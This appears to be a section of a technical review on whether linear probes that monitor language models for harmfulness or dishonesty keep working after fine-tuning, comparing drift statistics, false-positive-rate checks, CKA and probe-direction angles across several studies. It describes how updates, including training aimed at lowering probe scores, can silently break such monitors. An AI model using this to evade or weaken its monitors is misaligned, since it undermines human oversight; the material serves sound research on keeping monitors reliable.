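Most of these cases were easy to predict. In 41 of the 63, the false-positive rate changed by no more than a factor of 1.5, so predicting "no change" every time would have scored 65%. The other 22 cases are a better test. The two-moment model succeeded in 17 of them (77.3%), and the version without the change in spread succeeded in nine. The first phase had more movement, and spread mattered even more. Of the 120 first-phase cases in which the rate moved, the two-moment model succeeded in 103 and the version without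 the change in spread in 32. However, Shire and Kim developed the model on those first-phase data.

The two-moment model can explain a change only after it has happened, because it takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the new checkpoint's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it is meant to explain. Anyone who has those scores can directly count how many reach T. Shire and Kim also built a check that uses separate stored prompts and can serve as a flag. The two-moment model also covers only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether harmful ones still score higher.

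It did worse when Shire and Kim used it to make real predictions. They added a constant to every score, which does not change AUROC, and predicted the resulting false-positive rates from the unshifted data. Only 65.6% of the predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, and every miss involved a downward shift. This may be partly because few harmless prompts remain above T after such a shift, so an error of one or two prompts greatly changes the ratio of predicted to actual rate. Shire and Kim's own test did not support their proposed explanation that the scores share an unusually heavy upper tail.

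### A long move may hardly matter

Small fine-tunes illustrate why the direction in which activations move matters more than the distance. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) and on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), then measured how far each one moved the average activation of harmless prompts. After 100 training steps, the general adapter had moved it by 17.5 units and the safety adapter by 22.3, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single feature.

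The two movements were similar in length, but the cosine between the movement and the probe's direction was −0.0014 for the general adapter and 0.0352 for the safety adapter. Multiplying length by cosine gives the part of the movement that affects the score. This was about −0.02 units for the general adapter and 0.78 for the safety adapter, more than 30 times as large in magnitude. The probe's true-positive rate rose by 3.4 percentage points under the general adapter and 10.5 under the safety adapter.

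Even the safety adapter's movement was nearly perpendicular to w. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction's cosine with w would average about 0.012 in absolute value. Total activation drift sums over all 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of which are irrelevant to a given probe. Shire and Kim trained each adapter only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

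### The signal usually survives

The main evidence is Duan's recovery test, in which new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.948. Because 98% is a median, recovery could have been much poorer in a few cases.

New probes also worked well in Shire and Kim's study, where the frozen probes had kept most of their ranking ability. Shire and Kim refitted probes at every tested layer and took the median change in AUROC for each update. The median of these values across 16 sets of layers was +0.002. The median change was positive in all eight sets that went from a base model to a chat model, so the chat models may represent harmfulness slightly more clearly.

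Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. They also performed at chance on models trained from a different random seed. The information the probes needed was still in the activations, however. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new checkpoints and, without using labels, fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the new activations to the old ones. The map restored the probes' normal performance in all nine cases.

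Dingeto then restricted the map to find out how the activations had moved. Rotation alone recovered about half of the probes' lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions, so continued training had done more than rotate them.

The 1,500-step figure is not a general limit on how long a probe stays valid, because Dingeto trained only small target models, of at most 160 million parameters, and the effect of a training step depends on the learning rate and the data. Shire and Kim's adapters, trained for up to 400 steps on a model more than 40 times as large, left the average probe's ranking largely intact.

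The closest evidence on dishonesty comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned models to lower their scores on probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models had about the same AUROC as probes on the original models.

### When the signal really goes

Dingeto also produced two cases in which new probes failed. In one, a training objective pulled a model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. At every strength tested, this removed content that probes had been able to detect, and new probes lost accuracy too. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, did not change, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the loss.

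For the other case, Dingeto gave Pythia-160M, a small open model, an extra training objective that made the presence of 64 chosen words easy for a linear probe to read. Dingeto then dropped that objective and continued ordinary language training, fitting new probes along the way. The new probes' average AUROC fell from between 0.98 and 0.99 to about 0.84 after 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level of a model trained without the extra objective. Probes for words outside the chosen set stayed at about 0.80 throughout. Altering these activations barely affected the model's behaviour, and further training may have failed to preserve the information because the model did not use it. Dingeto ran this test with a single random seed.

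Both cases involve unusual training objectives, unlike a routine fine-tune, but they disprove the assumption that a good enough map or a new probe can always fix a monitor.

### The same directions can take on new uses

Realignment treats an update as a change of coordinates that moves the same information to a new place. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account of fine-tuning. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, each a direction that tends to respond to a recognisable concept. Features learned from a base model could reconstruct the activations of its chat version about as well as the base model's own, but they activated differently. Some had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and the researchers confirmed by intervening on these features that they help cause refusal.

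On this account, the prompts that activate a probe's direction can change even if the direction itself does not. If w overlaps with a feature that the chat model now uses for refusal, harmful prompts will score higher than before, as will harmless prompts that the model misclassifies as harmful. The false-positive rate could then rise with little or no loss of AUROC, as it did in most of Shire and Kim's base-to-chat cases. Neither study tested this connection directly.

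Changes of use also limit what a recovery test can prove. A new probe with a high AUROC shows that something in the activations separates the labelled examples, but not that the probe detects the same property as the old one. For example, a replacement harmfulness probe might detect whether the model will refuse, and would then miss harmful requests that the model would answer.

### Why did ranking fail in one study and hold in the other?

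Duan found that the signal survives, as did Shire and Kim, but they disagree about how often the frozen direction stops detecting it. Their results differ even for LoRA updates alone. Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs had a median AUROC change of −0.009, compared with −0.037 for Duan's LoRA cases. Shire and Kim's updates mostly shifted and stretched the scores, while many of Duan's also turned the signal away from w.

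Shire and Kim say the difference is unexplained, because their data cannot separate the effects of the model, the prompts, the target and the amount of training. Their analysis of the last token position, which Duan's probes also use, gives one clue. On the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, AUROC fell by 0.019 at the last position and by 0.004 when the probe averaged over the user's words. On OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, it fell by 0.048 at the last position and rose by 0.003 with averaging. Averaging over many tokens may help by cancelling some of the variation that a slightly turned direction would otherwise pick up as noise.

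Reading position can't be the full explanation. On the other seven updates, AUROC at the last position fell by at most 0.012, and even the drop on OLMo-2 was slightly smaller than the one at which Duan counts a probe as stale. Neither study fitted both kinds of probe to the same set of fine-tuned checkpoints, which would test this explanation properly.

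## Can shifts in activation statistics flag a failing probe?

Shifts in activations can flag some failing probes if they are measured through the probe's own scores. Total activation drift is a poor guide because most of it doesn't affect any given probe. On Shire and Kim's updates, an estimate based on the probe's scores for stored harmless prompts caught 92% of large changes in the false-positive rate. But a test that uses only harmless prompts can't show that a probe still recognises harmful ones.

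For all of these measures, a developer first runs a stored set of prompts through the old and new checkpoints and compares the activations at the probe's layer. The general measures need no labels, but tests of the false-positive rate need prompts that the developer already knows are harmless. The developer can reuse the prompts used to set the threshold T.

### How far the activations moved

The simplest measure is the distance between average activations,

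D = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages over the stored prompts before and after the update, and the double bars give a vector's length. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this distance to compare several ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A few coordinates with large values can dominate it, so Shire and Kim first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on the old checkpoint.

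If half the prompts' activations move in one direction and half move equally far in the opposite direction, the movements cancel out and D is zero. An alternative is to measure the distance between each prompt's two activations and then average the distances. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) does this with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The average distance reached about 11% under standard supervised fine-tuning and 5% under self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs.

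The same study measures whether items keep their positions relative to one another. If the items move a lot but their relative positions change little, they moved together. This doesn't establish that a probe's threshold is wrong rather than its direction, because rotating every activation also preserves the relative positions and can ruin the probe's ranking of the items.

Activations can drift even when the weights stay the same. Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two graphics processors and found that the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, though the false-positive rate barely changed. Changes to the text around a prompt can matter much more. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe fitted under the original prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt (1 is perfect), but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. Neutral padding of the same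 length degraded the probe similarly. A developer who changes the system prompt and the weights together would also need to run the new checkpoint with the old prompt format to find out which change caused the drift.

### Allowing for the spread

A move of a given length matters more in a direction where activations normally vary little. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D_M = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀))

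Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the old activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how they vary together. A shift of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as a distance of 10. This scaling might suit privacy probes if Duan is right that they depend on low-variance directions.

Whatever direction w a linear probe at that layer uses, its average score on these prompts can have moved by at most D_M (the Mahalanobis distance) standard deviations of its old scores. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold T allows 1% false positives, the average has to rise by 0.27 standard deviations to double the false-positive rate, or fall by 0.25 to halve it. So if D_M is below 0.25, a shift in the average alone cannot have doubled or halved the rate.

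Few fine-tunes are likely to pass such a strict test, because movement in one direction out of thousands is enough to fail it. The matrix is also hard to estimate, because with 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A developer with only 1,000 prompts cannot invert it without adding assumptions or first reducing the number of dimensions.

The Fréchet distance includes changes in spread:

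D_F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀Σ₁)^½)

where Σ₁ is the new covariance matrix and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is simply the squared change in the average plus the squared change in the standard deviation.

The distance has no natural cut-off. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses it to compare fine-tuned image generators with their originals and cautions that the values are meaningful only relative to one another. A cut-off for a language-model probe would likewise have to be set by comparison with other updates to the same model. A probe could also fail while the total distance stays small, if it depends on a particular concept that the update damaged. In *DriftScope* (2026), adapting image generators sometimes severely damaged particular concepts while the average change stayed small.

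### Testing for any difference at all

A two-sample test calculates how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares such tests on image classifiers, with the images changed and the classifier kept fixed. The calculations are the same when the prompts are kept fixed and a model update changes the activations.

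One test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The vectors x and x′ are two different old activations, and y and y′ are two different new ones. The function k is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If both sets have the same distribution, MMD² is about zero.

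The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one coordinate at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

Z = max |F₀(z) − F₁(z)|

where F₀(z) and F₁(z) are the shares of old and new values at or below z. Testing thousands of coordinates creates thousands of chances for a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of tests. At a 5% level with 4,096 coordinates, at least one p-value has to fall below about 0.00001.

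Neither test is well suited to activations after an update. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the activations almost certainly differ, and with enough prompts a test will detect the difference whether or not it matters. Rabanser and colleagues note that shifts are often harmless in practice and that nobody can calculate the new error rate directly without labels. Their most successful approach applied the tests to a classifier's outputs instead of the raw data. The equivalent for a misalignment probe is to test for a shift in its scores.

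Two recent methods measure a narrower set of activation changes, though neither is specific to a particular probe. One of them, *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), passes the change in each activation through a sparse autoencoder, removes features that mostly reflect style, then squares and sums the rest. It needs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and some clean fine-tunes for comparison. On a small Qwen model, it perfectly separated clean fine-tunes from those in which 1% of the training examples were harmful medical advice. Fine-tuning on harmless persona data or random tokens produced no signal.

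*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) instead projects the drift onto seven directions that represent character traits. Within each model architecture, dangerous checkpoints were among those that moved the most, but the size of the movement along the main axis was not enough to separate them from harmless ones.

Both methods look for dangerous training, which is a different problem from finding a broken probe. Ordinary fine-tunes made many of Duan's probes stale.

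### Nine fine-tunes of one model

Shire and Kim's full LoRA series on Mistral-7B extends the earlier comparison of Alpaca and PKU-SafeRLHF with a second safety dataset, HH-harmless, and runs of 25 and 400 steps. The lengths below measure how far the average activation of harmless prompts shifted at layer 12, in the same standardised units as before.

| Training data | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Length × cosine (arithmetic) | Rise in true-positive rate (points) |
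|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 | 3.9 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 | 3.4 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 | 2.9 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.0592 | 3.49 | 37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.0486 | 1.32 | 22.0 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.0565 | 1.32 | 21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.09 | 27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.78 | 10.5 |
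| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.0460 | 1.16 | 19.0 |

The products are not in the original paper. Because all nine runs use the same kind of probe on the same starting model, the product is roughly proportional to the change in the average harmless score.

The shift after 25 steps on Alpaca was longer than the shift after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the true-positive rate rose by only 3.9 points after the Alpaca run, compared with 10.5 after the PKU run. Any cut-off on length that flagged the PKU run would therefore flag the Alpaca run too. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the Alpaca run and 10.5 times after the PKU run.

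Length is still somewhat informative. The two longest shifts had the two largest effects, and the rank correlation between length and the rise in true-positive rate is 0.82, where 1 would mean that both rank the shifts in the same order. The product's rank correlation with that rise is 0.98.

The product also misses changes in spread and any separate movement of harmful prompts, because it covers only the average movement of harmless ones. It is slightly negative for the Alpaca runs, although their true-positive rates rose by about three or four points.

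On all three datasets, the false-positive rate averaged over the layers was furthest from its target after 25 training steps. Longer training did not increase the gap, contrary to Shire and Kim's prediction. With one run per version, this pattern could be due to chance.

The HH-harmless figures have a further weakness because the training conversations contained prompts from the researchers' evaluation data, 55 after 25 steps and 763 after 400. After Shire and Kim removed 826 possibly affected items, the HH-harmless runs still did more damage than the Alpaca runs. The researchers found no exact overlap in the other two datasets and treat PKU-SafeRLHF as the clean safety comparison.

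### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check avoids the problem of irrelevant movement by using only the probe's scores:

1. Score the stored harmless prompts on the old checkpoint, and calculate their average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
2. Score the same prompts with the same probe on the new checkpoint to get μ₁ and σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed, and calculate what share of each is above T.
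4. Divide the new share by the old one: G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀).
5. Flag the checkpoint if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. Shire and Kim average G over five probes fitted to different subsets of the training prompts.

In the earlier example, the average harmless score rises by 0.5 standard deviations and the spread by 20%. T goes from 2.33 standard deviations above the old average to (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2, or about 1.53, new standard deviations above the new one. The estimated rate rises from 1% to about 6.4%, so G is about 6.4 and the check flags the checkpoint. Even if the average stayed the same, an increase of about 13% in the spread would double the rate.

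The check uses the same two quantities as the two-moment model but computes them from the stored prompts. Shire and Kim tested it against the false-positive rate on separate prompts.

A developer with the new scores could also count how many reach T. At a 1% target, only about ten of 1,000 prompts do, with a standard deviation of about three. If an update raised the true rate to 1.5%, roughly one sample in eight would contain 20 or more false positives, and the rate would appear to have at least doubled. The estimated rate uses every score, which helps most when there are few prompts. With 200 stored prompts, it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the direct count did.

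### How the detectors compare

Shire and Kim compared several detectors on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They call a combination damaged if the probe fails closed or fails open on separate harmless prompts. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

| Detector | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
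| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | Above 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test catches the most damage, but it also flags nearly half of the undamaged cases. With 1,000 scores from each checkpoint, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level, even though it would raise a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. The test can also miss a change that affects only the highest scores. If 1% of harmless prompts moved from just below the threshold T to just above it, the false-positive rate would double, but the largest gap between the cumulative distributions might be only 0.01.

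*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a method that learns a confidence threshold from labelled data, then predicts accuracy on new data as the share of examples above it. Shire and Kim's version missed more than half of the damaged cases. However, it ranked the cases slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so a different cut-off might improve it.

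The AUROC rule applies Duan's staleness limits and requires labelled prompts. Those limits are meant to detect lost ranking, so the rule unsurprisingly missed nearly all of the threshold changes. A team needs separate checks to detect both problems.

Two-thirds of the cases in this comparison were damaged, so the alarms look more reliable here than they would be for a developer whose updates are mostly harmless. If one update in ten caused damage, half of the estimated-rate alarms and about a fifth of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms would be correct.

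The 156 cases also come from only seven updates, and layers of the same model are not independent tests. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first scores, and they report no confidence intervals for the detectors. The results are therefore weaker evidence than a test on held-out training runs would be.

The check's performance varied between updates. It flagged every damaged layer when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, but only about one of the three damaged layers in the same step for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the nine LoRA runs, it flagged 95.9% of damaged layers and passed 98.8% of undamaged layers. The Alpaca runs were an exception. The check flagged only 11% of their damaged layers, though these runs averaged fewer than two such layers. When Shire and Kim removed the overlapping HH-harmless prompts, the share of undamaged layers that passed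 in the safety runs fell from 98.7% to 78.4%, a drop they could not explain.

The normal approximation is least reliable when scores fall. In the earlier simulation of constant shifts, the check flagged 95.1% of the damaged cases but passed only 56.8% of the undamaged ones. At least 80% of its false alarms followed downward shifts. A direct count is a useful second check here, since it requires nothing beyond the scores.

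### Confidence can stay high when a probe fails

A simpler idea is to track a probe's average confidence on live traffic, which requires no stored prompts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested this by adding artificial drift to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier uses. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 (chance), but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. The classifier's confidence depends only on a score's distance from the decision boundary, so it can stay high when random noise pushes the score far onto the wrong side.

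The paper describes a drift of about 1° as enough to cause this collapse, but its own formula for random noise gives a drift of about 31°. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.6, which is enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by that much. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that real updates may move activations differently. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on confidence, but it doesn't establish that tiny updates break probes.

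### The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic

A probe's false-positive rate can rise much more on one set of harmless prompts than on another. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, its false-positive rate rose by 17% on WildGuardMix but grew to 2.2 times its previous level on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. A check based only on WildGuardMix would pass this update, even though users asking harmless questions that contain such words would be blocked far more often.

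The effect can be much larger. At layer 16 of Mistral-7B, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5% in the base version to 48% in the chat version. A developer who expects many such prompts should store some of them and calculate their false-positive rate separately, because a few dozen mixed in with 1,000 ordinary prompts would hardly change the overall rate.

### Harmless prompts cannot reveal lost detection

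The 60° rotation in the earlier example made the probe miss most harmful prompts but left the false-positive rate at 1%. It also left the average and spread of the harmless activations unchanged. Computed on harmless prompts alone, D, D_M and D_F would all be zero, and G would be 1. Comparing each prompt's old and new activations would show that the activations had moved, but not whether the probe could still detect harmful prompts.

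In Shire and Kim's updates, scores for harmless and harmful examples usually moved in the same direction, so a falling false-positive rate is a useful warning of missed detections. But none of those probes was stale, so the results do not show how well the estimated-rate check works when a probe can no longer rank harmful examples above harmless ones.

A direct way to detect a failing probe is to keep some labelled harmful prompts and score them after each update. Even 100 prompts would reveal a large drop in the true-positive rate. At a rate of 75%, the standard error would be about four percentage points, far smaller than the drop between the two Mistral-7B-Instruct releases. This check is harder for deception probes, because their labels may no longer be correct after the update.

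It is also unclear whether activation drift can identify the fine-tunes that make probes stale. Duan's benchmark has hundreds of stale probes that could be used to test this, but Duan's predictor leaves out measured drift and uses only information available before anyone evaluates the updated model, such as the kind of update and the probe's original quality.

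## Can similarity to validated checkpoints flag a failing probe?

High similarity between a new checkpoint and a validated one is a poor reason to trust a frozen probe. The standard similarity score, CKA, stays the same when an update rotates or shifts all the activations, and either change can break a probe. The angle between probe directions fitted on the two checkpoints detects rotation, but it hasn't predicted how much AUROC a frozen probe loses. Low similarity is more useful because it gives a reason to retest the probe.

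### CKA and Procrustes distance

Both measures start by running the same n prompts through two checkpoints. Let X be the table of old activations at one layer, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, after subtracting the average activation from every row. Y is the same table for the new checkpoint. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from a calculation that is easier to picture. For each checkpoint, take the dot product of every pair of centred activations, which gives an n × n table of how alike the prompts are. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if both checkpoints arrange the prompts in the same pattern relative to one another.

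The measure was first used to choose a classifier's kernel, the function that scores how alike two inputs are. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) found that, on one task, an earlier version without centring gave higher scores to kernels that produced less accurate classifiers. Centring corrected this. Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA to neural networks in 2019. According to *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022), CKA was better than older measures at finding which layers of two networks correspond.

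Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of activations can fit the other after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

d = min over R of ‖X − YR‖_F

Each table is first scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The distance is then 0 for a perfect fit and at most √2, or about 1.41.

### A perfect score with a broken probe

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the stored set has four prompts. The harmful prompts have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the harmless ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The probe's score is the first coordinate and its threshold is 0, so it classifies all four correctly. The table shows what three updates would do.

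| Update | CKA | Procrustes distance | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate all activations by 90° | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Add 3 to every first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply every second coordinate by 5 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The rotation reduces the probe to chance accuracy. It moves the harmful prompts to (−1, 2) and (1, 2) and the harmless ones to (−1, −2) and (1, −2), so both groups score −1 and 1. CKA is still 1 because, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains, rotation leaves the dot product of every pair of prompts unchanged. The shift makes the probe flag every harmless prompt, but CKA centres the activations before comparing them, which removes the shift.

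This property is useful for comparing separately trained networks, which may perform the same computation in different coordinates, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out. But a frozen probe depends on the coordinates staying the same. Some papers, including *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), describe a CKA of 1 as meaning that fine-tuning left the activations unchanged. Relying on that reading would be a mistake when deciding whether to retest a probe.

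In the last row, the update stretches only the coordinate that the probe doesn't use, so CKA drops to 0.39 even though no score changes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1, because one of them rescales, duplicates or adds redundant features.

The number of prompts also affects the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier criticisms that researchers can push CKA up or down without changing how a network behaves, and that CKA drifts towards 1, even for unrelated data, when there are many more coordinates than prompts. For two independent sets of random numbers with n prompts and d coordinates, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.80 for 1,000 prompts and 0.98 for 100. The inflation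 should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a limited number of directions, but a developer with few prompts should still use debiased CKA.

### CKA on real updates

Shire and Kim compared CKA with the loss of performance at a frozen threshold in ten combinations of update and dataset. For each combination, they used the lowest CKA among the layers they tested, since it was the value most likely to reveal a change. It never fell below 0.855. It was 0.918 for the update from Mistral-7B's base version to its chat version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. It was 0.993 for the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

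To flag that Llama update, a developer would need a cut-off above 0.993, which would also flag many harmless updates. Ten combinations are too few to estimate a detection rate. The results show that CKA can miss a bad threshold, but they don't show how CKA behaves when a probe no longer ranks examples correctly, because AUROC barely changed on these updates at the layers Shire and Kim chose for their probes.

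*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found a similar mismatch between CKA and behaviour in vision-language models. The researchers trained models to stop complying with harmful requests in one format, text or images, and tested whether the training carried over to the other. In five of six cases, the effect carried over more strongly where CKA was lower, so CKA was somewhat informative. The exception was LLaVA, where training on text alone cut the success rate of harmful image attacks from 86% to 1%, although CKA on the image inputs was still 0.95. The experiment did not test probes, but a change in behaviour that large should be reason enough to retest one.

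CKA in that study stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. Earlier work on BERT, an older language model, also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers, according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). A developer should therefore compute CKA at the layer the probe uses, since a low value in the last layer may not matter for a probe in a middle layer.

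### The angle between two probe directions

A measure closer to the probe's job compares the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each checkpoint. The developer fits a direction w₀ on the old checkpoint and w₁ on the new one, and calculates the angle between them from

cos θ = (w₀ · w₁) / (‖w₀‖ ‖w₁‖)

The direction can be a probe's weights or the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Either way, the developer needs labelled prompts to compute it for the new checkpoint. The developer could use the same prompts to measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly, so using the angle saves no labelling.

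Similarity to validated checkpoints also hasn't predicted probe performance well. Tsatsos measured how far the safety direction, computed from differences in means, rotated between four base models and their successors, and compared the rotation with the change in a frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest.

| Base model | Rotation, distilled model | AUROC change | Rotation, chat model | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
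| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

In DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, the safety direction rotated by 30° to 35°, but no probe lost more than 0.011.

Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle and the change. Over all eight successors in the table, the rank correlation between the two is −0.83, meaning that larger rotations went with worse changes, but it is only −0.07 on the study's second set of prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench. With eight points and AUROC changes this small, the XSTest pattern may be chance.

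If rotation were the only problem and both groups of prompts were spread equally in every direction, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the new model's separation between the groups, or 82% to 86% for these distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the score. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four model families, and probes on the chat models didn't consistently keep more than cos θ.

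At this level, AUROC also drops only slightly when a probe loses some separation. A new probe fitted to the distilled Llama model reached 0.930. If the frozen probe had kept only 82% of that separation, its AUROC would still have been about 0.89.

A rotation of this size was ordinary in these models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as far as the safety direction. A 35° rotation of the safety direction therefore doesn't by itself suggest damage to the model's representation of harm.

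The angle also contains no information about the threshold. At their default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

No rotation in the study exceeded 35.1°, so its results don't show what happens at larger angles. The arithmetic for a rotated probe suggests that AUROC should eventually fall as the angle grows, and a very large angle would still be a good reason to look more closely.

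### How much of the angle is noise?

Two directions fitted on different prompts would differ even if the model had not changed. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) calculates by how much. The cosine similarity between two estimates of the same direction is called the noise floor, and the cosine similarity between checkpoints is evidence of change only if it is below that floor.

The calculation starts with n harmful and n harmless prompts in a model with d coordinates. Each coordinate has a standard deviation σ within a group, and the group averages are a distance δ apart. Split each group in half and estimate the direction separately from each half. The squared length of each estimate is on average δ² + 4dσ²/n, where the second term is sampling noise added up over all d coordinates. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the dot product of the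 two estimates averages δ². Dividing gives

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n(δ/σ)²/d

For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per group, Varshney measured a floor between 0.978 and 0.994, depending on the layer, which means two estimates from an unchanged model would differ by about 6° to 12°. With only 20 prompts per group, the formula gives a cosine of 0.78 at the layer with the weakest separation, so a developer could measure an apparent rotation of 39° in an unchanged model.

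A published comparison of refusal directions in full-precision and quantised versions of Llama-2-7B reported a cosine of 0.996, but not the number of prompts used to estimate it. If there were 512 per group, Varshney's two ways of extrapolating from the smaller model put the floor at 0.992 or 0.997, so even a cosine this high could be no better than the floor.

Varshney then tested quantised copies of the small Qwen model, using 89 prompts per group. The cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Quantisation can make the estimate noisier, so Varshney measured the floor inside each quantised model. In the 4-bit model, the floor was 0.980, with a spread of 0.005 between random splits. The observed 0.9647 is more than two spreads below that floor, and Varshney concludes that the direction really rotated, by about 15°. At 8 bits, Varshney detected no rotation,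 but the test could not detect drops in cosine smaller than about 0.01.

A real rotation does not necessarily harm a probe. Duan's frozen probes almost always kept their ranking after quantisation, including at 4 bits, and Tsatsos's still worked after rotations twice as large. Sampling noise does not explain those larger rotations either, because correcting the cosines for noise changed them by no more than 0.03.

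Comparing fitted probe weights is riskier. In Tsatsos's data, the cosines between the base model's probe and the distilled model's own probe were 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the cosines between the averages. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes fitted to the same model would differ, so there is no baseline for these cosines.

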